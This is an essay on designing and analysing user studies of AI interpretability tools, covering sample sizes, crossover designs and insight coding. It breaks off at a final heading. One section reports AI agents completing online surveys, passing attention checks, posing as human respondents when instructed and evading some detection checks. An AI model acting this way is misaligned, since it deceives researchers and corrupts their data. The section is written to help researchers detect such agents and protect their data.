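Another unsupervised study lost half its participants. In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) asked people with healthcare backgrounds to compare a chatbot with a dashboard. Both interfaces used the same methods to explain the same decision tree, a simple model that predicts heart disease. Participants used both in a counterbalanced order and answered questions about a different patient with each. They did this in their own time through Google Forms, for a €25 gift card.

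Ten people took part, but the researchers kept the data of only five. They refer readers to their limitations section for the exclusion criteria, but there they report only that they saw signs of "malicious AI assistance" or other unethical behaviour by people who wanted the payment. They don't describe a test that another researcher could apply.

The five remaining participants rated the chatbot higher than the dashboard for ease of use, clarity and understanding, with a median difference of two points on a five-point scale. Readers cannot judge whether the exclusions affected these results. If the excluded people preferred the dashboard, including their ratings could remove the chatbot's advantage. The exclusions also upset the counterbalancing, because five people cannot be split evenly between two orders, and the paper does not report how many people used each order.

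AI help is also unusually hard to recognise in this study because one of the interfaces was a chatbot, so a fluent, pasted answer might have come from the tool participants were supposed to use. Three of the five later joined Zoom interviews, which at least confirmed that they were real people and had opinions about both interfaces. Barbu and colleagues suggest supervising future sessions. With ten participants, supervision would have been a small burden compared with losing half the data.

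### How often participants use AI

AI help seems to be rare on Prolific overall, but several features of the PatchLens study made it more likely. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with records of their work on Prolific. Of these users, 68% had used ChatGPT for at least one submission, but they used it for only 1% of their 712,930 submissions. The share of submissions made with help from any AI could be higher, because most of these people also used other AI services.

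AI help was more common in longer and better-paid studies, and about half of the affected submissions used it for knowledge or reasoning. This makes it a concern for an hour-long study with a quiz, especially a quiz about how language models work, which a language model can easily answer. Lincroft and colleagues do not report checking for AI help.

Even a little cheating can affect the results of a small study. If two people in a group of 29 each used a chatbot and scored 13 instead of 8, the group's average would rise by 0.34 questions, which is more than a quarter of the gap between PatchLens and Transformer Explainer.

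Suspected AI use can differ greatly between recruitment platforms. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025. They suspected 8% of the 50 people on Prolific of using AI, and 84% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk. The Tübingen group recruited from Mechanical Turk in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the same checks might not be enough if the experiment were repeated today.

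AI agents, which can complete a whole study with no person involved, are a separate problem. Andrew Gordon and colleagues recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms for *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026). The detector they used flagged 11–16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk as AI agents and at most 1% on any other platform. Differences in the quality of human answers between types of platform were several times more important than the agents. However, Gordon works for Prolific, which funded the study and built the detector. In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the political scientist Sean Westwood objects that outside researchers cannot test the detector.

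*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026) gives much higher figures. Between 6% and 41% of participants failed its AI tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Failing a test does not prove that someone is an agent, but the two studies differ too much for anyone to be confident about the true rate.

### Which checks still work

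Standard attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer, are no longer enough to screen out AI agents. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026), Panda, Chona and colleagues found that agents running on small open models passed every such check in their test survey. Minimum completion times do not catch people who use chatbots either. The participants Xu and Malkin suspected of using one took about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, although that difference could be due to chance.

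Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, had nine agents complete one survey 40 times each. The cheapest cost only the electricity to run them, and the most expensive cost $1.81 per survey. These are the results for some of the checks, together with those from Xu and Malkin:

| Check | What it caught | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Logging copied and pasted text | Most suspected chatbot users; two of the nine agents, every time | Agents that type their answers |
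| Asking people whether they used AI | Nearly all agents in Xu and Malkin's tests | Every suspected user on Prolific; most agents told to pose as people |
| An instruction hidden from human readers | Five of the nine agents, every time | The other four |
| reCAPTCHA, which scores how human a visitor seems | Two of the nine agents, every time | Most runs by six of the others |

No single check caught every agent, but the paste log, the hidden instruction and reCAPTCHA together would have caught all nine in all 360 runs. Rilla and colleagues had not adapted the agents to evade these checks, so a determined cheat could be harder to catch. Honest participants also paste text sometimes, so a single paste is weak evidence of cheating.

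Attempts to stop participants using AI have had mixed results. Xu and Malkin asked one group on Prolific not to use AI and suspected nobody in it of doing so. They suspected four of the 50 people in a group they had not asked, but the difference could be due to chance. The request made Anthropic's Claude agent refuse the survey in all 30 attempts. Blocking paste on Mechanical Turk was less successful, because 29% of the responses were then low-quality, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

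In Rilla and colleagues' survey, open answers separated AI agents from people better than timing or ratings did, but judging one person's answers is difficult. Of the 100 researchers surveyed for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 had noticed AI-written answers, most often because of the writing style. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026), Wang, Mamaev and Leckie found that text detectors did little better than chance when an agent imitated a particular respondent. Looking for patterns across all of a respondent's answers worked better, but caught only 28% of these agents at a setting that wrongly flags 5% of real people. In a study of 61 people, that setting would wrongly flag about three.

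Multiple-choice quizzes are harder to protect because they contain no writing to examine. Prolific's check for AI-written text, which dates from May 2025 according to Prolific's *Authenticity checks*, covers only open questions. The company added a check for agents in February 2026. Its chief executive, Bradley, says in *AI agent debate* that this check was 100% accurate in internal tests, but it is meant to detect agents, not people who ask a chatbot for the answers.

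Unlike ordinary surveys, studies of interactive tools have logs that show whether someone really used the tool. The rule for excluding people has to suit every tool in the study. Requiring people to enter at least one prompt would have removed nobody from the PatchLens group but nine people from the Transformer Explainer group, who could use their tool without entering one. Time spent actively using the tool would be a fairer measure, provided the researchers choose the cut-off before they see any quiz scores.

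## What the cases share, and the choice between free exploration and set tasks

Cho and colleagues ran two studies of Transformer Explainer, so the seven cases fill eight rows.

| Study | People | Tools each person used | Order | Task | Time per tool | Setting | Main measure | Opinion or score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroViz | 31 | All 7 | Random | Explore freely | 5–7 minutes | Video call | Usability, workload and trust | Opinion |
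| ExCritique | 16 | Both | Counterbalanced | Find problems | 10 minutes | Video call | Problems reported | Count of unchecked opinions |
| ReTrace | 18 | All 3 | Balanced Latin square | Nine questions | No limit | Video call | Comprehension | Score |
| LatentGandr | 15 | Both | Random | Rebuild six pictures | No limit | Web-based, after a live demonstration | Distance from target, time | Score |
| Feature visualisations | 250 in main analysis | 1 of 5 | One condition only | 18 forced choices | Several seconds per question | Online, alone | Right answers | Score |
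| Transformer Explainer, first study | 145 | Both | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Preference | Opinion |
| Transformer Explainer, second study | 90 | 1 of 3 | One condition only | Study, then quiz | Up to 45 minutes | Online, alone | Quiz | Score |
| PatchLens | 61 | 1 of 2 | One condition only | Tutorial, then quiz | 54 minutes for the whole session | Online, alone | Quiz | Score |

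Everyone who took a quiz on how language models work had used only one tool, because people cannot unlearn the subject before trying another. ExCritique and ReTrace could let everyone use every interface because each interface came with new examples.

Two of the main results are based only on participants' opinions, and the researchers' own tool came first in both. Five others compare the researchers' tool with a rival on a count or a score. It came first in three, tied on accuracy in the LatentGandr study and did worse in the PatchLens study, though not conclusively. Seven results are too few to show that a new tool is more likely to come first on ratings than on counts or scores, but there is other evidence that ratings can mislead.

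### What exploration turns up

People often open these tools with a vague aim, such as finding out why a network keeps making a certain mistake. Open-ended exploration resembles this use more than a quiz does, and it can lead to discoveries that a quiz writer would be unlikely to anticipate. Before building PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues had 13 philosophy graduate students try logit lens in a programming notebook and then pursue a question of their own. One student, interested in gender stereotypes, typed "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several middle layers ranked "steward" highly, although the model's final answer was "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

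One student did not know how to draw a general conclusion about the model from one prompt. Several students also wanted to change something inside the model and see whether its answer changed, so PatchLens includes activation patching.

A set task can also allow unexpected findings. Hossain and colleagues asked participants to report any problem with the explanations or the automatic scores, and five of the 16 found a flaw in the Contrastiveness score. The software hides the answer options for this score. If the question is about the colour of a shirt, that leaves almost nothing to judge, so a low score is hard to interpret. If participants had been asked only whether each explanation was right, they would have had no reason to mention this flaw.

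Free exploration also avoids favouring a tool that happens to display the answer to a test question, as ReTrace's visualisations did. But it favours a tool that makes a good first impression, because participants have no test questions to get wrong.

### Two hours with SAEfarer

In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) tested SAEfarer almost entirely through exploration. The tool is for people who want to know what a text-classification network has learned. A sparse autoencoder supplies the features (6,144 in the researchers' example), and SAEfarer ranks them by how the network classifies the texts that activate them. For example, a user can find the features most closely linked to science stories that the network misclassifies as business news.

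Five PhD students who worked on interpretability or explainability each joined a two-hour video call. After a tutorial, they answered practice questions about one network so the researchers could check that they were reading the charts correctly. They then spent 30 minutes exploring a second network, which sorts news articles by topic. The researchers suggested questions, such as which features were associated with mistakes, but did not require answers. An interview followed.

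Some students found features with high error rates where the network's mistakes seemed reasonable. SAEfarer showed only a few words around each activation, so they could not tell whether the network had misclassified the article or the dataset had the wrong label. Most students wanted to see all the features a given text activates, which the tool could not show. One thought the quality of the autoencoder would limit the tool however good the interface was. The researchers could not easily have written a task to uncover these problems without already knowing about them.

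The sessions could not show whether SAEfarer is better than other tools. The students' SUS scores were 90, 70, 80, 80 and 75, an average of 79, but with only five people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70 to 88. Even a precise score would not show whether the same students would learn more from Neuronpedia, an existing tool for browsing such features. Adding Neuronpedia would have meant more training and another half hour of exploration, and the researchers would have had no obvious way to compare the remarks made about each tool.

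### What counts as an insight

Insight-based evaluation is meant to make such remarks comparable. People explore freely, and researchers count and grade what they discover. *Characterizing the Quality of Insight by Interactions* (He, Micallef and colleagues, 2020) says researchers proposed this method because time and errors on set tasks do not capture how well a tool supports exploration.

Researchers first have to decide what an insight is. In *What Exactly is an Insight?*, Battle and Ottley (2023) reviewed 41 papers and found four main definitions, which can give very different counts of insights. One of SAEfarer's features responds strongly to "shuttle" in stories about the Space Shuttle and more weakly to "shuttled" in a story unrelated to space. Suppose a participant says, "It fires on 'shuttle' in space stories. It also fires on 'shuttled' here, and this isn't about space. Maybe that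 makes the network take travel stories for science. Old spam filters had the same trouble with keywords."

| Definition of an insight | What counts | Number here |
|---|---|---|
| Utterance | Any observation about the data that the person mentions | 3, or 4 with the spam filters |
| Data fact | A pattern that someone can check in the data | 2 |
| Hypothesis | A claim to test, with facts as evidence | 1 |
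| Knowledge link | A connection between a finding and what the person already knows | 1 |

Battle and Ottley point out that counting utterances is easy to set up but leaves the experimenter to spot and validate each one. Data facts are easier to check, but counting them ignores the background knowledge that makes a fact matter. For comparing tools for interpreting networks, a sensible compromise is to count any testable claim about the network. That would include the participant's two facts and the hypothesis but leave out the spam filters.

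### Coding and grading what people say

Coders then have to find the insights in the recordings, and they may not agree. Lincroft and colleagues had a similar problem when two of them independently sorted 183 written comments about PatchLens and Transformer Explainer into 21 themes. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.47, or 0.58 when they grouped related themes. Both figures are below the usual standards. The coders resolved every difference by discussion, but another pair might have chosen different codes. Lincroft and colleagues sensibly based no firm conclusions on the counts. Think-aloud recordings could be even harder to code, because coders must also decide where one insight ends and the next begins.

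Ideally, coders would not know which tool a person was using, but a remark such as "when I drag this cell" reveals it. Someone else can remove such phrases from the transcripts before coding. Some people also report more of what they notice than others do, but a within-subject design largely cancels out this difference.

Once they have a list of insights, researchers can grade each one. He and colleagues used four criteria from earlier work: whether an insight is correct, how unexpected it is, how deep it is and how much it matters to specialists. They had 14 people explore a chart of cancer drugs and genetic mutations and type notes about what they found. Looking up further drugs or mutations tended to go with more unexpected insights, and examining details tended to go with more valuable ones. But the researchers acknowledge that earlier studies using these criteria had not produced promising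 results.

Each criterion has its own difficulties:

- **Correctness.** Battle and Ottley describe a study that checked people's remarks against statistics from the dataset. Checking a claim about a network usually means running the network on new examples, and even that can mislead. A phrase copied from an article into SAEfarer's test box may activate a feature differently, because the rest of the article is missing. Chance patterns are another danger. If none of 6,144 features had any real connection with the network's errors, about 307 would still appear to have one at the usual 5% threshold.
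- **Unexpectedness.** Something that surprises a person with the first tool will not surprise them again with the second. A within-subject study therefore needs a different network or dataset for each tool.
- **Depth and value.** The ranking of tools can depend on how much extra credit a deep insight earns. Suppose that people make six shallow discoveries with one tool and two deep ones with another. If a deep discovery is worth two shallow ones, the first tool wins by 6 to 4. If it is worth five, the second wins by 10 to 6. Researchers should fix these weights before they see any results.

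Insight counts are still useful for learning what kind of discovery a tool encourages. Mayr and colleagues compared set tasks, insight counting and the analysis of people's problem-solving strategies, according to He and colleagues. Insight counting showed which types of insight a tool helped or hindered, while studying strategies was better for working out how to improve the tool.

### Explanations that satisfy without helping

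Performance-based tasks can show that a tool people like does not help them. For *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), Shymanski, Brue and Sen recruited 189 people through Prolific and taught them to choose the best age for someone to start claiming a US state pension. Everyone practised on ten invented cases and saw the right answers. One group received no explanations. Another received useful ones, for example that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to increase the monthly payments. The third received empty, or "placebic", explanations, for example that claiming at 70 gives this person the most benefits in the long run. All three groups then took a test of ten new cases without help.

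| Group | Average error on the test, in years |
|---|---|
| Useful explanations | 2.52 |
| No explanations | 2.87 |
| Empty explanations | 3.05 |

People who had received useful explanations made significantly smaller errors than those who had received empty ones (p = .0025), yet the two groups were about equally satisfied with the AI agent that gave the explanations. The researchers' equivalence test indicated that any difference in satisfaction was smaller than half a point on a seven-point scale, though this result was barely significant (p = .048).

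This is good evidence against using satisfaction to measure understanding, but it does not show that ratings are useless. Two of the three satisfaction statements were about enjoying the agent, and people can enjoy an agent that teaches them nothing. When asked more directly whether the explanations had helped, people rated the useful ones 0.30 standard deviations higher (p = .091). A study of this size had only about a 40% chance of detecting a difference that small. Each person also saw only one kind of explanation, whereas people in a within-subject study would see both and might notice that one was empty.

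People also seem to judge explanations partly by how well they are doing on the task. In the pension study, those who made smaller errors on the test gave the explanations higher ratings for explanatory power (r = −0.32 between rating and error). The researchers argue that these ratings reflected people's performance more than the quality of the explanations.

In the PatchLens study, people who rated their own understanding higher tended to score higher on the quiz, with correlations of 0.44 among PatchLens users and 0.52 among Transformer Explainer users. But on average, PatchLens users rated themselves slightly higher than Transformer Explainer users did, even though they scored lower on the quiz. Self-ratings can therefore help identify which people know more without showing which tool taught them more. Fifteen of the 61 participants also gave themselves the same rating on all nine topics.

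Tests can also show that people have learned nothing, or that they understand less than before. Lincroft and colleagues describe research by Zhao and colleagues on interactive web pages about four topics. Understanding improved on three topics, but test scores fell on the fourth, large language models. Scores on that topic also fell in the control group, which had no tutorial, so the web page may not have caused the drop.

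### When the scored task is the wrong one

The usefulness of a score depends on the task used to measure it. Many tasks are proxies for whatever people will eventually use the tool to do. For example, guessing which of two photographs activates a unit more is a proxy for understanding a network well enough to fix it. Shymanski and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Buçinca and colleagues, who concluded that neither ratings nor tests of people's understanding reliably predict how well people perform when they work with an AI system. They recommended measuring this joint performance directly.

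For a tool like SAEfarer, the equivalent would be to measure whether developers who use it fix more of a network's faults. That could take weeks, so researchers often use a proxy instead. They should then limit their conclusions to what people did in the study. The objection is weaker for a teaching tool such as Transformer Explainer, because understanding is its purpose and a good quiz measures that fairly directly.

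Scoring can also change how people behave. Li and colleagues hid the distance to the target, as Dang and colleagues had done, and their participants asked to see a similarity percentage. People given such a number might match the target more closely but learn less about the controls.

One advantage of a scored task is that other researchers can reuse it. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) adapted the covered-photograph task from 2021 to test a new kind of feature visualisation. The study randomly assigned each person to see images from one of two versions of the new method, images from the older method, or no images. Rerunning the older conditions was wise because the new experiment had 57 questions instead of 18 and showed four reference images at a time instead of nine.

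### Inferential tasks as a middle way

Suh, Mosca and colleagues (2022), in *Inferential Tasks as an Evaluation Technique for Visualization*, propose tasks that people solve by exploring but that still have right answers. An inferential task has four stages:

1. The participant makes a particular chart, such as sweatshirt sales for each month of 2016.
2. They look for a pattern in it.
3. They search the rest of the data for another product with a similar pattern.
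4. They compare the two charts and either accept the match or keep looking.

Suh and colleagues tried this online with Voyager 2, a data exploration tool that recommends charts, and Polestar, one that does not. Participants explored a dataset about films. In the easier task, they plotted each film's rating against its number of votes and looked for another variable with a similar relationship to the rating. This task had up to six combinations to check and two right answers, while the harder task had up to 30 combinations and one right answer.

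People using Voyager 2 were more accurate on the easier task and faster on both. But overall accuracy was low, especially on the harder task, so being faster was not much of an advantage. The researchers also could not tell whether people had misread the first chart or had understood it and failed to find a match. Asking people to write down the pattern before searching would help to distinguish these cases. Suh and colleagues suggest doing this to stop people inventing a pattern afterwards to fit their answer.

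The same idea could work for tools that look inside networks. A researcher might show participants a SAEfarer feature that responds to sports statistics, usually in texts the network correctly classifies as "sports", and ask them to find a feature with the same relationship to business news. SAEfarer already calculates how the network classifies the texts that activate each feature, so the researcher could list the right answers in advance.

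The instructions would need careful wording, because a participant asked only for a "similar" feature might reasonably choose another one that responds to numbers. Specifying the relationship would make marking fairer but leave participants less to discover. Suh and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and present inferential tasks as a supplement to simple tasks and free exploration.

### Exploration first, questions afterwards

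Researchers can also combine free exploration and set tasks in one session. When Felder and colleagues tested their early ReTrace designs on four experts, each expert first explored reasoning traces in every interface and then answered the questions later used in the main study. Four experts were too few to rank the designs by score, but their comments helped the team decide which designs to keep.

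Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, combined free exploration with set tasks on a larger scale. They made 12 mock-ups of explanations for a network that identifies birds, covering three types of explanation, each in one static and three interactive versions. All 24 participants explored every mock-up for up to about two minutes, then said which parts of the bird the explanation presented as most and least important. Each mock-up used a different photograph, and two bird experts helped choose photographs of similar difficulty. The video call sessions took 90 to 100 minutes.

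Watching people explore revealed behaviour that their answers could not. One interactive version let people edit the bird, such as by changing its wing colour, and see how the explanation changed. Half the participants found this overwhelming. In 61 of 72 trials, participants changed one thing at a time and undid each change before trying another, which is a sensible way to isolate the effect of each change. Six people used the edits to work out what a confusing static explanation meant. This is a source of carryover, because someone who tries the interactive version first may find the static one easier afterwards.

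Free exploration also gives people practice with the controls, so they waste less time when the questions begin. But someone who spends ten minutes on the part of the network that the questions cover will do better than someone who looked elsewhere. The score then partly measures whether the tool leads people to the tested material. That is fair if the aim is to find out what people learn on their own, but if a study compares how clearly two tools explain the same thing, everyone should see that material before answering.

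In a within-subject study, the questions also affect later exploration. After the first mock-up, participants in the bird study could expect to be asked for the most and least important parts, so they were probably looking for them. Only the first exploration was fully free. Researchers could let people explore every tool before asking any questions, but people would then answer about the first tool from memory, after learning from all the others. It is often better to accept that later explorations are less free and to analyse the first one separately, with the usual loss of precision.

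Putting the questions before the exploration is useful mainly for training. The SAEfarer study used practice questions about a different network, so participants could learn to read the charts without learning anything about the network they would explore, including where to look in it.

The timing of ratings also matters. PatchLens participants rated usability and mental demand before the quiz, so the quiz could not affect those ratings. They rated their understanding of each topic right after the quiz, when they knew how hard the questions were. Shymanski and colleagues cite an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people rated their understanding lower after taking a test. Researchers can ask for this rating both before and after the questions. A larger fall with one tool would suggest that it had given people more false confidence.

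## A worked design for comparing three interfaces

Suppose a team has built Map, a new interface for looking at the features inside an image classifier, and wants to know whether it helps people find faults in the classifiers they train. The team, its interfaces and its results are invented, but most of its choices are based on what went well or badly in real studies.

Much of the design follows from how the team words its question. The team could answer "Which interface is best?" with ratings alone, but to answer "With which interface do people correctly identify more planted faults after ten minutes?" it needs a scored task, a time limit and several faulty networks.

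### The same information in every interface

The study compares Map with two other interfaces, List and Graph. All three show the same 200 features. Each feature comes with nine photographs that strongly activate it and, for each class, such as "husky", a number for how much the feature raises or lowers that class's score. List is a sortable table, Map puts features that respond to similar photographs close together, and Graph draws lines from each feature to the classes it affects. Since the information is the same, any difference in results should come from the layout and controls.

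Sixt and colleagues found that a sorted grid did about as well as counterfactuals and better than concepts, so List could be a serious rival despite its plain appearance. They also kept the number of images the same for every aid. No interface in this design describes a feature in words, because participants could then copy a label such as "snow" without working anything out.

### Three networks with six faults each

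A participant who finds a network's fault using List would already know about it when using Map, so each participant needs a different network for each interface. The team trains three versions of one classifier, A, B and C, which have similar accuracy but different faults. For example, most of A's training photographs of huskies include snow, so A learns to treat snow as evidence of a husky. To keep the difficulty similar, the team gives each network two faults involving backgrounds, two involving other objects and two involving marks such as logos.

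A planted cue is a fault only if the network uses it. Sixt and colleagues encouraged their network to use colour by making it informative where the animal's legs were ambiguous. The team checks whether the network uses each cue by editing one cue at a time in test photographs. It keeps a fault only if the edit changes at least 20% of the network's predictions, and treats a cue as irrelevant only if the edit changes at most 2%. This leaves out borderline cues, which would have no clear right answer.

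After ten minutes with an interface, participants close it, list the faults they noticed and then judge whether each of 12 statements is true, such as "The network uses snow as evidence of a husky". Six are true. The main score is the number judged correctly, so guessing gives an average of 6. Software can mark these answers without using any information about which interface the person used. The written list is a secondary measure, included because recognising a fault in a statement is easier than noticing it unprompted.

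The team could instead ask participants whether they would recommend the network for deployment, as *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) did, but this measure could miss faults that participants had found. In pilots by Sixt and colleagues, people called a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased.

The 2022 study also warned only one of its two groups that the model might rely on misleading cues. In a within-subject study, all participants know about the faults by the time they use the second interface, so the team tells everyone at the start that each network has faults, but not how many. The results will apply to people looking for faults, but may not apply to people who have no reason to suspect any.

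### Orders and minutes

The six possible orders of three interfaces balance position and sequence, as in the ReTrace study. Giving each order its own sequence of networks also pairs every interface with every network equally often:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List, A | Map, B | Graph, C |
| 2 | Map, C | Graph, A | List, B |
| 3 | Graph, B | List, C | Map, A |
| 4 | Graph, C | Map, B | List, A |
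| 5 | List, B | Graph, A | Map, C |
| 6 | Map, A | List, C | Graph, B |

With 48 participants, each group has eight people. Sessions take place by video call, and a moderator from outside the team introduces the interfaces under neutral names.

| Part of the session | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Consent and introduction | 5 |
| Training, 4 minutes per interface | 12 |
| Exploration, 10 minutes per interface | 30 |
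| Written list and 12 statements, 5 minutes per interface | 15 |
| SUS and raw NASA-TLX, 3 minutes per interface | 9 |
| Break | 5 |
| Interview | 10 |
| Total | 86 |

Participants train on all three interfaces before the first trial, which should make carryover more equal. They use a practice network with its own faults, so the training reveals nothing about A, B or C. The training also includes two practice statements. Without them, participants would have the advantage of knowing what the questions are like only in their second and third explorations.

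Participants rate each interface straight after its statements, while they still remember it. They don't learn their scores, because knowing them could influence the ratings. The interview comes last because a question about, say, backgrounds could lead participants to look for them in the next network.

The total is realistic, since Hossain and colleagues needed 60 to 75 minutes for two interfaces. If sessions run too long, the team can save about ten minutes by halving the interview and replacing the SUS with the Single Ease Question. Shortening the exploration would be a mistake, because all three interfaces would score close to 6 if people found almost nothing in five minutes. Dropping Graph is better, because it saves 22 minutes and leaves only one comparison.

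### How many people

For one paired comparison, the number of participants is approximately:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² / d_z²

As in the PatchLens calculation, the 1.96 is for a 5% threshold and the 0.84 for an 80% chance of detection. If d_z is 0.5, n is 7.84/0.25 = 31.4, or 32 people. A t-test also has to estimate the standard deviation from the data, which takes about two more people. That makes 34, the figure given by Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*

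Three interfaces allow three pairwise comparisons, so the significance threshold for each falls to .05/3 = .0167 and the critical value rises from 1.96 to 2.39. The formula now gives 42 people, or about 45 with the correction for the t-test, which we round up to 48, the next multiple of six.

The 80% power target is a convention. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, explains that accepting a 20% risk of missing a real effect and a 5% risk of a false positive means treating the false positive as four times as serious. At a threshold of .0167, the ratio is 12 to 1. A team that is especially concerned about missing a real improvement could aim for 90% power, which takes about 57 people, or 60 to have equal numbers in each interface order.

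The choice of d_z matters more than any of these refinements. Brysbaert recommends starting from the smallest effect that would matter. The 0.56 from the ExCritique study is an unreliable guide to the true effect. With 16 people, a difference is only significant if the observed d_z is above about 0.53, so any significant result will look at least that large, whatever the true effect.

The team decides that Map would be worth adopting if people judged 1.5 more statements correctly with it, a quarter of the distance between guessing and a perfect score. The team assumes that scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 and that a person's scores on two interfaces correlate at 0.3, the highest average that Kitchenham and colleagues found. The differences between a person's two scores then have a standard deviation of 2.5 × √(2 × 0.7) = 2.96, and d_z is 1.5/2.96, or about 0.5. The team would need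 96 people to detect a difference of only one statement.

More statements would also help, because they reduce the effect of luck. If luck accounts for 40% of the variance in scores, doubling the number of statements would reduce the number of people needed from 45 to about 33. But each network would then need 12 faults, probably more than anyone could find in ten minutes.

A sample of 48 is large for this kind of research. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a survey by Caine in which the median user study at venues such as CHI had 20 participants and three-quarters had 46 or fewer. Smaller samples can reliably detect only large effects. *Visualizing Placement Proposals for Window Arrangement in Mixed Reality* (2026) compared four conditions with 24 people and needed a d_z of about 0.73 to have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference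 between two of them. In the design described here, that d_z would correspond to a difference of 2.2 statements.

Even 48 people are too few to rank three interfaces reliably. If Map beats List by 0.5 and Graph is halfway between them, the study has only about a one-in-four chance of detecting each 0.25 gap. Brysbaert calculates that establishing the full order would take 195 people.

Power software can also give badly wrong sample sizes. Some programs take the difference divided by the ordinary standard deviation and then adjust for the correlation themselves, so a researcher who enters d_z counts the correlation twice. In Brysbaert's example, this gives a sample of 8 instead of 52. Brysbaert and *A tutorial on using the paired t test for power calculations* both warn about partial eta squared, another common effect size. Converting it to d_z with the formula for separate groups doubles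 the result, and the sample size here would then be about 10 people instead of 34.

### The cost of separate groups

To match the precision of the within-subject study, each separate group needs 1/(1 − ρ) times as many people as that whole study. Two groups therefore need 2/(1 − ρ) times as many in all, the formula Lakens gives in his 2016 post. At a correlation of 0.3, that is about 90 people instead of 32 for one comparison. Three groups need 3/(1 − ρ) times as many, or about 180 people instead of 42 at the stricter threshold.

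If each participant used only one interface, sessions would be shorter, at about 37 minutes, but 180 of them would take 111 hours, compared with 69 hours for 48 full sessions. The team would also have to find 180 people who train image classifiers. Paying the 48 participants Hossain and colleagues' rate of $25 an hour would cost about $1,700.

### The analysis plan

The main analysis is a mixed model of the 144 scores:

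score = average + interface + position + network + participant + error

Interface, position and network are fixed effects, so the model estimates a separate value for each interface, each position and each network. Participant is a random effect, like the person term in the Transformer Explainer analysis.

Because the design is balanced, the position and network terms don't change the estimated difference between Map and List, but they do make it more precise.

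The terms also correct the estimate if someone drops out and upsets the balance. Li and colleagues reviewed 83 crossover trials of glaucoma treatments. Of the 62 trials with missing data, 52 left out the participants with incomplete data. A mixed model can still use the two scores from someone who leaves before the third interface.

The sample-size formula is for a paired t-test, so it only approximates the power of this model. Replying to a reader of his 2016 post, Lakens says he and his colleagues simulate data when they plan to use mixed models. The team could do the same by generating 2,000 artificial studies in which Map has an advantage of 1.5 statements, running the planned analysis on each, and counting how often it detects the advantage.

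The same model works for total SUS and NASA-TLX scores. For a single rating from 1 to 7, the team uses ordinal regression with the same terms. This estimates how each interface changes the chance of a rating above each point on the scale, without assuming that the steps from 3 to 4 and from 6 to 7 are equal. The Friedman and Wilcoxon tests from the NeuroViz study also suit ratings, but they cannot adjust for position or network.

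The team applies the Holm correction once, to the three comparisons of the main score. The smallest p-value must be below .0167, the next below .025 and the largest below .05, and testing stops at the first that fails. The team compares unadjusted p-values with these thresholds to avoid correcting twice, as Sharma and Rawassizadeh did. It treats the ratings as secondary and reports them with confidence intervals.

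Finally, the team compares scores from the first interface each person used. With only 16 people per interface, this check can reliably detect only differences of about 2.5 statements or more. It also has to adjust for the network, because each interface comes first with only two of the three networks. If Map leads by two statements overall but trails in the first turn, the team should report the conflict and be cautious about the lead. The team should not switch to the first-turn result, given the false positives Senn found with that approach. Reporting first-period results separately is easy and lets readers look for signs of carryover, but only 16 of the 83 trials that Li and colleagues reviewed did so.

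### What to pilot

Pilots are useful for fixing the interfaces, the statements and the timetable, but Brysbaert calls them "next to worthless" for estimating effect sizes. If a pilot with 12 people found a d_z of 0.5, the result would be consistent with a true d_z anywhere from about −0.1 to 1.1.

Sixt and colleagues went through more than ten pilots, and this team needs at least three:

1. Three or four experts use every interface while thinking aloud. After a similar pilot, Felder and colleagues added a colour legend and limited how many items users could expand at once.
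2. About 20 people judge all 36 statements without seeing any interface. They should get about half right. If they do much better, some faults are guessable and the team should replace them.
3. About a dozen people complete full sessions using List with all three networks. This shows whether one network is much harder than the others, whether scores are close to 6 or 12, and how long everything takes.

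Nobody from the pilots can take part in the main study, since they would already know the statements.

### What to register in advance

After the pilots and before the first real session, the team registers its plan with a public archive that records the date. The plan includes:

- the main score and the answers to all 36 statements, hidden from the public until the study ends
- the six groups and how the software assigns people to them
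- the sample of 48, with no analysis of the scores until everyone has finished
- the rules for excluding people and replacing them within the same group
- the analysis, including the correction and the first-turn check
- the 1.5 statements that would make Map worth adopting

*Registration of phase 3 crossover trials on ClinicalTrials.gov* also asks researchers to state how the analysis handles repeated measures and whether it includes period effects or lets the treatment effect vary by period. The team's model assumes that an interface's advantage is the same in every position and with every network. Testing whether Map helps with network A but not with network B would take far more people. In Brysbaert's calculations, detecting an advantage that disappears under one of two conditions takes about four times as many people as detecting one that holds under both.

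The exclusion rules should depend only on what happens before the first trial. Sixt and colleagues excluded anyone who failed a comprehension test twice, and the team can do the same with its practice questions. Each exclusion removes a participant's scores for all three interfaces, so it is less likely to favour one interface than it would be in a study with a separate group for each.

### Results that would count against Map

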